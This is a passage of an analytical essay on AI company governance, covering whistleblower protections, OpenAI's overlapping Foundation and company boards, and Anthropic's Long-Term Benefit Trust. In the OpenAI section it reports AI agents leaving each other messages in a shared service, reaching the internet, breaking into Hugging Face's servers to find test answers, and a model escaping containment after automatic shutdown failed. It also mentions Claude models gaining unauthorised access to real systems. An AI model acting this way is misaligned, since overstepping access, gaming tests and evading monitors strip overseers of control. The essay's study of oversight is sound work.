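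Luskin (2025) welcomed the internal channel but thought the protections were too narrow. They exclude contractors and most engineers, who may notice a danger without being responsible for managing it, and they don't cover serious harms below the catastrophic threshold. Sayidali and colleagues describe OpenAI's dismissal of a senior safety executive in January 2026, weeks after she had objected to a product launch and raised child-safety concerns. OpenAI said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Even if the company did retaliate, her concerns would probably not have met SB 53's definition of a catastrophic risk.

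Employees not covered by SB 53 must rely on general laws that protect people who report lawbreaking. Federal law protects staff of publicly listed companies if they report suspected shareholder fraud. In August 2026, Sayidali and colleagues were still urging Congress to expand its proposals for an AI-specific whistleblower law. A draft federal bill would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Depending on its final wording, the bill could override parts of SB 53.

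### How equity changes an employee's choice

Suppose an engineer believes that her company is about to release a dangerous model. If she objects, there is a 30% chance that the company will delay the release, and a delay is worth $500,000 to her. There is also a 20% chance that it will dismiss her, in which case she will lose her unvested shares. If she resigns quietly, she loses those shares but can take a job elsewhere that is worth $200,000 more to her. Nobody would offer her that job after a dismissal. The table shows what she can expect to gain or lose compared with keeping her current job and saying nothing.

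| Unvested shares | If she objects | If she resigns | What she does |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | +$150,000 | +$200,000 | Resigns |
| $500,000 | +$50,000 | −$300,000 | Objects |
| $2 million | −$250,000 | −$1.8 million | Stays silent |

An employee who disagrees with the company's leaders leaves if she has no shares to lose, and the company loses a critic. A moderate stake has an effect similar to loyalty in Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, because it keeps her at the company while objecting is still worth the risk. If her stake is large, she stays silent because she has too much to lose. OpenAI's old exit agreements made this problem worse by putting vested equity at risk too.

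If a law like SB 53 cut the chance of dismissal from 20% to 5%, the engineer with $2 million in shares would gain $50,000 on average by objecting, so she would object. But a delay may also reduce the value of her shares, and whistleblower law can't protect her from that loss. If the shares fell by 10%, a successful objection would cost her $200,000, and the delay would be worth only $300,000 to her. Objecting would then cost her $10,000 on average, even with the lower chance of dismissal. If she had more than $5 million in shares, she would lose more from a delay than she gained and would prefer the early release.

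Staff pressure can serve either the mission or the share price. In November 2023, employees demanded the return of a leader whose dismissal had endangered a lucrative share sale. Those who criticised Brockman's political donation had much less to lose, because a smaller donation was unlikely to make their shares less valuable. The seven employees who funded Guardrails Alliance are better evidence that some employees put safety first, since they spent their own money to support rules that might reduce OpenAI's profits. But their donations don't show what most employees would do if a delay cost them a tenth of their wealth.

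Employees may find it easier to support a slowdown that applies to every company, because their own employer would not fall behind. In July 2026, more than 1,200 AI workers, including senior executives at competing companies, asked the US government to help build the tools needed to control the pace of AI development (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers are asking for Washington's help*).

### Why employees are an unreliable safeguard

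An AI company's employees are an unrepresentative sample of the people who understand the technology, because researchers who think nobody should build such systems are unlikely to apply, and leaders choose whom to hire from the rest. Pressure from colleagues may narrow the range of opinion further. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher whom OpenAI dismissed in 2024, says he was among the few who refused to sign the staff letter of November 2023, according to thezvi's summary in *OpenAI #8*.

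Fear of retaliation is harder to measure. In autumn 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate an incident that OpenAI revealed in July. Its AI agents had escaped from a test and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, an AI development site (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). Korbak was the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently. He said the company told him, only verbally, that it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

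Wang said OpenAI accused her of reading an executive's email. She said the company had given her access for recruiting, and that she had asked its IT staff to remove that access. OpenAI denied punishing anyone for raising safety concerns. It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct by all three, but it did not publish the details.

Outsiders cannot tell who is right, and most of the researchers' former colleagues probably can't either. Even a justified dismissal may frighten employees if they do not know which conduct led to it. SB 53 might not have helped Korbak, because it does not protect disclosures to METR. Only three months earlier, however, OpenAI employees had openly funded their president's political opponents. Sneha Revanur, who runs the AI policy group Encode, told Fearn that this suggested they felt able to oppose their leaders. Employees may feel safe criticising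 a donation but much less safe discussing a security failure with outsiders.

Critics also leave, and each departure makes the remaining staff less likely to object, as Hirschman warned. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher, cited limits on what he could publish as one reason for leaving OpenAI, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* describes a pattern across technology companies in which executives gradually cut a safety team's funding, some members protest publicly, and the company dissolves the team and declares its work everyone's responsibility.

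A resignation can still have a large effect outside the company. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, accusing it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", and his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*). Two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports that the warnings alarmed members of Congress. But by resigning, Coxon gave up any direct say in what Anthropic did next.

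Automation may eventually weaken employees more than any of this. Their threat to leave works because the company cannot continue without them, and it weakens as AI systems take over more of the programming and research. In the game between OpenAI's board and its staff, the board would have refused to give in if it had placed more value on an organisation without staff. Automation could raise that value for any leader facing a revolt. A smaller staff would also mean fewer witnesses to what the company was doing.

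Some employees, such as those who supervise large numbers of AI agents, may become more important for a time. But a company can replace ten people or buy their loyalty more easily than it can with a thousand. Employees who want lasting influence therefore have the same reason as founders to secure formal rights while the company still needs them. They could ask for a staff-elected board seat, or for a rule that safety reviewers report directly to the directors.

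## One group of directors for a charity and its company: OpenAI since 2025

Reporting directly to the directors helps safety reviewers only if the directors are free to act on what they hear. At OpenAI, most directors sit on both the board of the business and the board of the charity that controls it. This overlap dates from October 2025, when OpenAI recapitalised, meaning it exchanged the existing ownership claims on its business for new ones.

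### The recapitalisation

Until 2025 the charity managed the business and was entitled to any profits above the investors' cap. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a public benefit corporation (PBC) that would run itself, while the charity paid for projects in fields such as health care and education. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, Kathy Jennings and Rob Bonta, pressed OpenAI to change this plan, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). In May 2025 OpenAI agreed that the charity would stay in control.

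On 28 October 2025 the charity became the OpenAI Foundation and the company became OpenAI Group PBC. Investors and employees now hold ordinary shares, whose value has no upper limit. According to OpenAI, the Foundation started with 26% of the company, worth about $130 billion. Microsoft had roughly 27%, and employees and other investors had the remaining 47%. The Foundation also received a warrant, which gives it the right to more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. Not For Private Gain objects that the warrant gives the charity a reason to favour speed when the public may need caution.

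The Foundation's stake has probably shrunk since then. In March 2026 the company raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion, including the new money. If it issued new shares for the full amount, the earlier shareholders kept about 86% of the company. Not For Private Gain (2026) calculates that the Foundation's stake would then have fallen to 22.3%, worth about $190 billion.

The Foundation's power to appoint the company's directors comes from its Class N shares, not from this stake. Bracy (2026) points out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that the Foundation could sell every ordinary share and still choose the board. The company also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell itself or create other shares that vote on directors.

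Selling its ordinary shares would still weaken the Foundation somewhat, because shareholders could more easily reach the two-thirds vote they need to remove directors. If every ordinary share carries a vote and the Foundation holds 22.3%, the other shareholders need about 86% of their own votes to reach two thirds without it. If the Foundation sold all its ordinary shares, shareholders would need only 67%. But the yearly limit on such removals would still apply, and the Foundation would choose the replacements.

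### What the attorneys general required

The two attorneys general set almost the same conditions, California in a memorandum of understanding and Delaware in a statement that it would not object. The most important condition is that OpenAI Group's directors may consider only the mission on questions of safety and security, though PBC law normally requires directors to balance it against other interests.

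According to Bracy, the company's charter contains this rule but does not define "safety and security". Under the California Attorney General's memorandum, the rule covers everything that members of the Safety and Security Committee do in that role, so the committee may be able to bring a disputed matter under the rule simply by taking it up.

The Safety and Security Committee, part of the Foundation's board, oversees how the whole group develops and releases models. It can demand further safeguards or halt a release, even if the model passes the company's own risk thresholds. The memorandum also required a contract giving the committee a right of approval over the company's safety-related actions. OpenAI has published neither this contract nor the board resolution of September 2024 that sets out the committee's powers, so outsiders cannot tell exactly how far those powers extend.

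The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may not sit on the company's board. He attends its meetings as an observer and receives everything its directors regularly receive, and any other safety information they are given. The conditions also required that, within a year, a second director serve only on the Foundation's board.

Under a less noticed condition, the company must give the Foundation, free of charge, the staff, technology and support it reasonably needs for its mission. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides.

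### Counting the overlapping directors

| Date | Foundation directors | Also on the company's board | On the Foundation's board only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| October 2025 | 8 | 7 | Kolter |
| July 2026 | 10 | 9 | Kolter |
| September 2026 | 11 | 9 | Kolter and Paul Christiano |

Christiano led OpenAI's research on alignment (making AI systems behave as intended) until 2021, then founded a nonprofit in the same field. According to the OpenAI Foundation, he joined its board and safety committee in September 2026 and observes the company's board without a vote. The number of directors who sit on both boards had risen by two in July, so it is now higher than when the attorneys general set their conditions.

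Christiano's appointment clearly meets Delaware's condition of at least two directors who do not serve on the company's board. California's wording is less clear. It refers to a "current" Foundation director, which could mean someone already serving in October 2025. On that reading, one of the overlapping directors should have left the company's board, and OpenAI itself had written that a second director would "transition" to the Foundation alone. Even the critical *OpenAI Report Card*, published a year after the deal, accepts that his appointment met the requirement.

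The Foundation can dismiss the company's directors, but all nine of them also sit on the Foundation's board, so they largely control whether they are dismissed. Kolter and Christiano would need four of the nine to join them for a majority of six.

The safety committee has a similar problem. According to 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, it had four members at the time of the deal. Kolter was the only Foundation director without a seat on the company's board, so the other three must have sat on both boards. If all four have stayed, Christiano is the fifth member and directors who sit on both boards still have a majority.

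Not For Private Gain also counts six directors with commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Altman has invested in companies that supply OpenAI or work with it. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs Sierra, which builds chatbots on OpenAI's models, and Adam D'Angelo's Quora is a large customer. David Vélez and Robin Vince run financial companies that buy OpenAI's products, and Adebayo Ogunlesi's investment firm is a partner in a data-centre fund. These six are a bare majority of the Foundation's board and two thirds of the company's.

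The memorandum requires most of the company's directors to be independent, but the company's board decides whether a director's outside interests compromise that independence. According to the *OpenAI Report Card*, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chip maker Cerebras about two months after the deal, and Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo all held shares in Cerebras. Such a contract may be good for OpenAI, but directors need to be able to question it without offending colleagues who profit from it.

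### A decision that divides a director's duties

On safety, a director who sits on both boards has the same duty in each role, to serve the mission. On most other subjects, the two duties differ.

The Foundation is considering whether to ask the company for free computing power to study diseases. Providing it would cost the company $2 billion in lost sales, and the Foundation's experts think the research would do as much good as $1 billion in grants. The Foundation owns about 22% of the shares, so it would bear about $440 million of the loss. Dana sits on both boards. As a Foundation director, she should vote to make the request, because the expected benefit to the mission exceeds the Foundation's share of the loss. As a company director, she must also consider the other shareholders, who would lose $1.56 billion, and she could reasonably conclude that the company should resist.

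The condition on resources settles this dispute in the Foundation's favour if its board finds the request reasonable. But Dana and the eight colleagues who also sit on both boards may never make the request, because they already know how unwelcome it would be at the company. They could stay silent without breaking a rule or casting an improper vote. A director who served only the Foundation would not have this reason to stay silent.

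The usual remedy is for conflicted directors to stand aside, which here would leave two people to decide for the Foundation. The Foundation could formally delegate such requests to those two and give them their own lawyer. The memorandum instead requires overlapping directors to take annual training from outside lawyers and the company's chief compliance officer on their two sets of duties. Training may help Dana recognise the conflict, but it won't remove it.

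A delay to a model's release can also bring a director's duties to the charity and the company into conflict, depending on how the directors classify it. If they treat it as a safety question, they may consider only the mission, but if they treat it as product timing, the company's directors must also weigh shareholders' losses. Whoever puts the item on the agenda may therefore influence which duty applies.

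### Following a model to release

Astra, a model OpenAI developed in 2026, is an example of this process. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from September, rated it "Critical" for cybersecurity. With the right tools, the model could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. It was the first model to receive this rating under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's internal rules for dangerous capabilities.

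Under these rules, employees test a model, and the internal Safety Advisory Group assesses the risks and recommends safeguards. Stokel-Walker explains that Altman or someone he designates then decides whether the model is safe enough to release. The Foundation's committee can ask for more evidence, require more safeguards or stop the release. If the company defied the committee, the Foundation's board could replace the company's directors.

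| Step | If the people involved are poorly informed | If they have a conflict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Employees test the model | They may miss a dangerous ability or not pass on a warning | They may play down a result that would delay the launch and lower the value of their shares |
| Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards | It may address only the risks it has heard about | Its members may hesitate to obstruct their own employer |
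| Chief executive decides | He may approve the release on incomplete advice | He may favour a launch that raises his standing or helps companies he has invested in |
| Safety and Security Committee reviews | It may not know that there is anything to stop | Most members probably also owe duties to the company's shareholders |
| Foundation's board enforces the decision | It may hear only the company's version | Nine of its eleven members would be voting on their own seats |

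A chief executive with a conflict of interest cannot force a release past a committee that knows the facts and is willing to use its power. Poor information is harder to overcome, because each body relies largely on the one before it for what it knows. In 2023, Murati checked Altman's account of the legal advice on GPT-4 Turbo only because she could ask the lawyer herself. Committee members need to be able to do the same. A poorly informed committee could also halt a safe model, though the company could correct this by providing better evidence.

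OpenAI's Preparedness Framework did not specify safeguards for models rated Critical. OpenAI had intended to write them before any model reached that level, but Not For Private Gain notes that the company gave Astra the rating before updating the document. OpenAI therefore had to write the safeguards while it was preparing to release the first model they would apply to. This makes the committee's independent judgement more important, because the committee had no agreed text against which to check the company's proposal.

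### The case for the structure and the case against it

OpenAI argues that overlapping boards avoid "fragmented governance" and let the mission and commercial success advance together. A better argument is that directors who sit on both boards see the company's budgets and plans in the course of their work, unlike many separate supervisory boards. They can also act quickly, without one board having to persuade the other. But Kolter and Christiano, as observers, receive the same papers, which suggests that the Foundation can get much of this information without giving its directors a second set of duties.

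Jennings presented the conditions as a guarantee that safety would come first. Both attorneys general can hold OpenAI to them, and the structure protects the mission better than the plan of December 2024, which would have left the charity with no control. Some critics agree, including Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, who told Stokel-Walker that the settlement was stronger than the earlier proposals. But she also said of directors who sit on both boards that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

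Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen went further when the deal closed, telling The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the Foundation's control was "illusory" because no one had ever seen the Foundation impose its values on the company. The *OpenAI Report Card* concludes that OpenAI met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control but not their intent.

Bracy and her co-author Orson Aguilar, who both lead nonprofits, make what looks like the opposite complaint. They warn potential buyers of OpenAI's shares that a charity will control their investment and has a legal duty to put its mission above the share price. Both complaints can be right, because the Foundation has enough legal power to cost investors a great deal of money, but the people who would use that power have strong reasons not to.

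### The committee's record in 2026

The best evidence that the committee uses its powers is Kolter's testimony in Musk's lawsuit in May 2026. He said the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model, that its questions had held up other releases, and that nobody had pushed back. This counts against Weissman's view that the Foundation's control is illusory. But the committee already existed in 2024, and OpenAI has not disclosed which models were delayed, when or for how long. If nobody pushed back, that may be because the company respects the committee, or because the committee asked only for delays the company could easily accept.

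The Hugging Face incident in July was a harder test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces it to May, when AI agents in training began leaving each other messages in a shared software service. By 26 May one of them had used the service to reach the internet. An internal team noticed some of this activity in late May, but the leaders who handled an outage of the same service in July had not learned how significant it was.

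Not For Private Gain reports that at the end of June, staff had linked suspicious activity to a cybersecurity test but advised that stopping the test "was not required". After the outage, OpenAI repaired the service and resumed testing. Within days, the agents had broken into Hugging Face's servers to look for answers to their test. OpenAI discovered their activity only on 19 July. It had software that could read the models' reasoning and flag such behaviour, but had not run it on these tests. OpenAI believes that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

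These facts are stronger evidence that the directors were poorly informed than that they put profit first. If the leaders handling the outage did not understand the earlier warnings, the committee probably knew even less. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the warnings. Commercial pressure may have contributed to the decision to resume testing so quickly, but OpenAI's account does not show whether it did.

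The committee's best-known power is to halt a release, but the harm in this incident occurred during testing, before OpenAI had any plan to release the main model involved. The committee also oversees how OpenAI develops models, so it could have required monitoring of all such tests in advance, but it would have needed to know which tests lacked it.

In response, OpenAI paused one important form of training on its latest models for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. An organisation that cared only about speed would be unlikely to accept these delays and costs, although OpenAI also had a business reason to prevent a second break-in. OpenAI presented the pause as a company decision.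 It had said in July that the committee would oversee the investigation, but its August account of the incident does not mention the committee.

On 20 September another research model escaped from a restricted training environment through a gap in the system that controlled its internet access, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model ran for another two and a half hours. Under the rules OpenAI had announced in August, staff were supposed to pause an activity within 30 minutes of a severe alert unless they could show it was a false alarm. OpenAI stopped training again, and Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (2026)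 reports that the upgrades made after July had not been enough.

The second escape is more awkward for the committee than the first, because its members knew about the danger by September. They could hardly have inspected the shutdown software themselves, but someone working for them could have asked the company to rehearse a shutdown and report how long it took. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. Taylor, who chaired both boards, testified in May that the company "ensures safety" and that the Foundation was a "grantmaking organization", which suggests he did not think oversight needed its own staff.

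The Foundation can afford such staff. Twenty specialists at $1 million a year each would cost $20 million, or 2% of the $1 billion that the Foundation planned in March to spend over the following year. Its board also has the right to require the company to provide people and access free of charge. The lack of visible staff therefore appears to be the directors' choice, and it is the critics' best evidence. It does not prove that the overlap caused that choice, since part-time directors of many organisations fail to hire their own staff. But a board with fewer ties to the company would have had less reason to be content with the company's own reports.

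Two later developments might help if OpenAI connects them to the committee. In November, OpenAI announced that outside assessors from four organisations, including METR, would work inside the company (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*). If these assessors reported directly to the committee, they could give it an independent view of the company's safeguards. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, argues that structured safety documentation should be mandatory before any advanced training run of this kind continues. If the committee had to approve that documentation, it could stop a dangerous project before training, when the company had spent less on it and the model had not had a chance to escape.

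## Trustees with no financial stake: Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

If OpenAI's charity tried to replace the company's directors, most of the charity's directors would be voting on their own seats. Anthropic avoided this problem by letting its Long-Term Benefit Trust choose most of its directors. The trustees do not sit on the company's board and own none of its shares.

When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it said that a dangerous AI model could harm millions of people who had never dealt with the company and who, unlike its customers and suppliers, could not bargain for terms to protect themselves. Public benefit status did not solve this, because only shareholders can elect, remove or sue directors. Anthropic therefore created what it called "a different kind of stockholder", which would make directors answer for the public's interests as well as investors' returns.

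### How the trust works

John Morley, David Berger and Amy Simmerman, lawyers who helped to design the trust, described its terms in 2023. It has five voting trustees, and a Delaware trust institution performs a few administrative tasks that keep the trust under Delaware law. The trust's purpose mirrors the company's, so the trustees must see that Anthropic combines profit with its mission and considers the people its conduct affects. They therefore may not simply ignore shareholders. At OpenAI, by contrast, the company's directors may consider only the mission when they decide a safety question.

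The trust's power comes from a class of stock called Class T, which lets it elect and remove certain directors. Class T now consists of a single share with no claim on profits and no expiry date, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. The trust was to elect one of five directors at first, then two, then three, because Anthropic wanted time to correct mistakes in an experimental structure. Anthropic's 2023 certificate of incorporation set the last step for 24 May 2027 or eight months after the board determined that the company had raised $6 billion, whichever came first.

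Since February 2026 the trust has had the right to elect four of Anthropic's seven directors, and it kept that right when Anthropic sold shares to the public in November. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, bases this account on the final prospectus and adds that one of the four seats requires additional approval. If that approval must come from someone outside the trust, the trustees can freely choose only three directors, one short of a majority.

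Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. The trustees have since chosen their own successors by majority vote, and they serve one-year terms that they can renew without limit. The 2023 terms required them to consult the company's directors and chief executive about candidates. Under the final prospectus, they give advance notice to the board's nominating and governance committee.

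Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and one of its founders, sits on that committee, which hears about new trustees in advance. She can do so because Nasdaq, which normally requires such committees to be independent of management, exempts a "controlled company". Anthropic qualifies because the trust controls its board, as KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* explains.

Short terms let the trustees review one another every year. They also make dissent risky, since any three trustees who agree could presumably decline to renew the other two.

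The trustees may ask Anthropic for any information or resources reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose. The company may refuse, for example to protect confidential customer information or to avoid an expense that clearly exceeds the benefit. The exception for customer information could matter most after an accident. In July 2026 Anthropic (2026) reported three incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, and records of such incidents may well contain other organisations' private data.

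Anthropic must also notify the trust before certain major actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else, but this requirement does not let the trust block them. Trustees who opposed a transfer could lobby the directors and, if that failed, replace the ones they had elected. For a sale or transfer of at least half the voting power, however, the 2023 certificate gave them five calendar days, which is very little time to find new directors for a company of this size.

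*Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* article, says the trust can block major decisions. That seems right only in this indirect sense. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that, according to Anthropic's IPO filing, the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy.

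### Ways to change or overrule the trust

Anthropic called the trust an experiment and wanted to be able to repair it, but making it easy to change would also make it easy to dismantle. The 2023 documents included several ways to amend the trust's terms, in an attempt to balance flexibility with durability.

The trustees and the shareholders could change the trust's rules by agreement. The trustees and the board could do the same, but only until the trust gained the power to elect a majority of directors, because after that the trustees could have picked a friendly board and rewritten their own rules with its help. A large enough majority of shareholders could also change the trust without the trustees' consent, which Morley and colleagues called a failsafe for shareholders against the trustees. The required majority rose over time because Anthropic expected the trust to need fewer fixes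 as the stakes grew.

The certificate of incorporation also required at least 75% of the directors to approve any amendment affecting the trust, in addition to a shareholder vote. On a board of five that meant four votes, so once the trust had elected three directors, they could have blocked any such amendment.

Anthropic revised the certificate in September 2026. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) found nothing in the new text that allowed other shareholders to override the trust. Converting the Class T share into an ordinary one required the trust's consent and large majorities of several share classes. loops inferred that any override must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published.

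The public offering brought a new charter and a new way for the founders and employees together to overrule the trustees, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The founders already control the general vote, and employees hold shares that carry votes only on limited matters.

| Way to change the trust | 2023 terms | After the November 2026 offering |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trustees and shareholders agree | Allowed | Probably still allowed, but the founders control the general shareholder vote |
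| Trustees and directors agree | Allowed until the trust could elect a majority of the board | Lapsed under the 2023 terms, since the trust can now elect four of seven |
| Shareholders act without the trustees | Allowed with a large majority that rose over time | Founders and employees can overrule the trust together |
| Outside investors act alone | Possible in principle if they held enough votes | Not possible through the general vote, where they share less than 49.9% |

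The last row concerns critics' early fear that Amazon and Google, as very large investors, might assemble the majority needed to abolish the trust. Zinner reports that Amazon owns 14.6% of Anthropic's stock and Google owns 13.4%, but as non-voting Class N shares. The trust is now much safer from investors than it appeared to be in 2023, and its survival depends mainly on the founders and staff.

The company and groups of large, long-standing shareholders can also go to court to enforce the trust's terms. They would have to show that the trustees had broken those terms, so they could not use a lawsuit to amend the trust. But the terms require the trustees to balance shareholders' interests against the mission, so a group of investors could at least argue that the trustees had got the balance wrong.

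### Directors, trustees and empty seats

The trust has elected four directors.

| Director | Background | Joined | Position in autumn 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jay Kreps | Co-founder of the data company Confluent | May 2024 | Resigned in May 2026 |
| Reed Hastings | Co-founder of Netflix | May 2025 | Lead independent director |
| Chris Liddell | Former official in Trump's White House | February 2026 | On the safety and risk committee |
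| Vas Narasimhan | Chief executive of the drug company Novartis | April 2026 | On the safety and risk committee |

These appointments came slowly. Anthropic had expected the trust to elect its first director in 2023, but Kreps joined the following spring. Anthropic had announced more than $13 billion of funding by November 2024, though some of it may not have counted towards the certificate's $6 billion milestone. But the trust's directors became a majority only when Narasimhan joined on 14 April 2026.

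They lost that majority within weeks, when Kreps resigned. loops presumes he had a conflict of interest. His seat was still empty in early October, leaving three directors elected by the trust and three by shareholders. Under the certificate then in force, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest in the matter. He therefore held the deciding vote for at least four months while Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public. No investor or founder had taken the majority from the trust, and the trustees could probably have restored it by appointing a replacement.

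The trustees may have had good reasons for the delay. Few people are both qualified to direct a company of Anthropic's size and free of ties to its customers and competitors. But anyone who treats a board majority as the public's main protection should be uneasy that the trust went without one for so long.

The trust has had trouble filling its own posts too. Two of the first five trustees left within a year. Jason Matheny, who runs the research institute RAND, left in December 2023, and Paul Christiano, now an OpenAI Foundation director, left in April 2024. Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank, joined in June 2025. In January 2026 Anthropic announced the appointment of Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's supreme court, and the departure of Kanika Bahl and Zachary Robinson.

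Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, joined in July (Anthropic, 2026), and the Harvard astrophysicist Christopher Stubbs followed in October (Kahn, 2026). By then Cuéllar was no longer a trustee, and a fifth post was vacant. Nine people have served in a little over three years, and the trust has apparently not had five members since December 2023. Only Neil "Buddy" Shah, its chair, has served throughout.

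Turnover of this kind weakens a supervisory body, because new trustees need time to learn what to ask and know much less about past decisions than the company's managers do. It may also help, because trustees who arrive from outside have had less time to befriend the founders.

The trust's expertise has changed as well. Anthropic's filing describes trustees with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. Christiano was a leading AI safety researcher, but the four trustees of October 2026 made their careers in global health, national security, economics and physics. Mowshowitz concludes that the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than for AI safety. That also fairly describes the directors it has elected. Such people can recognise a badly run process or an evasive chief executive, but they will depend on others to judge whether a safety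 test was adequate.

Outsiders have difficulty tracing the trust's influence on particular releases. In 2026, for example, Anthropic at first offered Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking abilities, only to selected organisations. The trustees act through private advice and the directors they elect, so a cautious release like this might reflect their views or only those of management. Their one regular chance to speak in public is a short commentary at the end of Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026), but criticising the company there is slightly awkward because Anthropic publishes the report.

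### The pause commitment of February 2026

The clearest test of the trust so far came in late February 2026, when Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling dangerous abilities in its models. Since 2023 the policy had committed Anthropic to pause development if its safety measures could not keep up. The new version dropped this unilateral commitment and relied more on nonbinding plans. Anthropic argued that if one careful developer stopped alone, less careful ones would take the lead.

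Under the earlier policy, the board had to consult the trust before approving changes, but the trustees could not veto them. The trustees did not object in public.

The trust was not at full strength that month, apparently having three trustees after the departures in January. It had just gained the right to elect four of the seven directors, but Narasimhan had not yet joined the board, so the trust's directors held three of the six occupied seats. If Kreps, Hastings and Liddell had all opposed the new policy, it would have lacked a majority, although the chief executive might have been able to break the tie. It seems much more likely that the trust's directors did not unite against the change than that Amodei overrode half the board on Anthropic's best-known safety promise without anyone revealing it.

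This doesn't mean the trust failed. The trustees may have sincerely accepted the argument about pausing alone, which also persuades many people who worry about AI. Anthropic was still making that argument in October, when its filing, as Mowshowitz reads it, treated slowing down as something the whole industry would have to do together. The trustees may also have disagreed but decided the matter was not worth a fight, or they may have heard about the change too late to influence it. Each of these would lead to the same public silence.

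The trust gives the public an indirect say in who sits on the board, but it did not protect the promise to pause, which was in a company policy that the board could rewrite. If the founders had put the promise in the certificate of incorporation and required the trustees' consent to remove it, the trustees would have had to take a position. Requiring the trustees to publish their advice whenever Anthropic weakens a safety commitment would do less, but outsiders could at least learn whether they had objected.

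### Is the trust powerless?

Soon after the trust's launch, critics began to argue that it might have no real power. They reason that the trust matters only if it can do something shareholders dislike, but shareholders can change or abolish it without the trustees' consent. The trustees know this and will avoid provoking them, so this power restrains the trust even if shareholders never use it. Anthropic could refute the argument by publishing the trust agreement, and the critics take its refusal as a sign that the terms are weak.

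A trust could be useful without ever defying shareholders, for example by choosing directors who ask better questions. Anthropic said in 2023 that it did not expect the trust to interfere in ordinary business, where it thought the mission and profits were usually compatible. But it created the trust for extreme events, when the interests of shareholders and the public are most likely to diverge, so the critics are right to judge the trust mainly by what it could do then.

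In 2023 shareholders could abolish the trust, though nobody outside the company could say how easily. The trust's designers defended this power as a failsafe for a new and untested body. Investors might also have refused to fund a company that five outsiders could damage without any remedy. Since the public offering, mainly the founders have had this power, and only with the employees' support. As a result, the trust could probably support a cautious chief executive against impatient investors, but it would have much more trouble restraining founders whose staff supported them.

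An override can affect the trustees' decisions even if it is never used, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the trustees consider replacing their directors to stop a release. Stopping a dangerous model would be worth 100 points to the mission, and the upheaval would do 15 points of harm whether or not the model was dangerous. If nobody could overrule the trustees, they should act whenever they put the chance of danger above 15%. If the founders and employees would overrule them half the time, they should act only above 30%, because 15 ÷ (100 × 0.5) = 0.3. The override does make the trustees more cautious, as critics say, but trustees who put the chance of danger at 40% would still have good reason to act, and they could make the dispute public even if they were overruled.

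Secrecy is weaker evidence, because companies commonly keep agreements with investors private and Anthropic may have had ordinary legal reasons to do the same. Even so, the complaint has lasted three years. In October 2026 loops was still asking for the trust agreement and for a separate voting agreement that might bind the trust to appoint directors in certain ways. Such an undisclosed duty could matter more than the amendment rules, since it would limit the trustees' power to appoint directors, which is the only strong power they have.

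Calling the trust powerless seems too strong, because it can fill a majority of the board, outside investors cannot remove it, and its appointees made up the board's whole safety and risk committee in October. But the trustees are not known to have used that power against management, and they left a deciding seat empty during an important period. A reasonable outsider might see the trust as a real check on investors but doubt that it would restrain the founders.

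### What financial disinterest leaves in place

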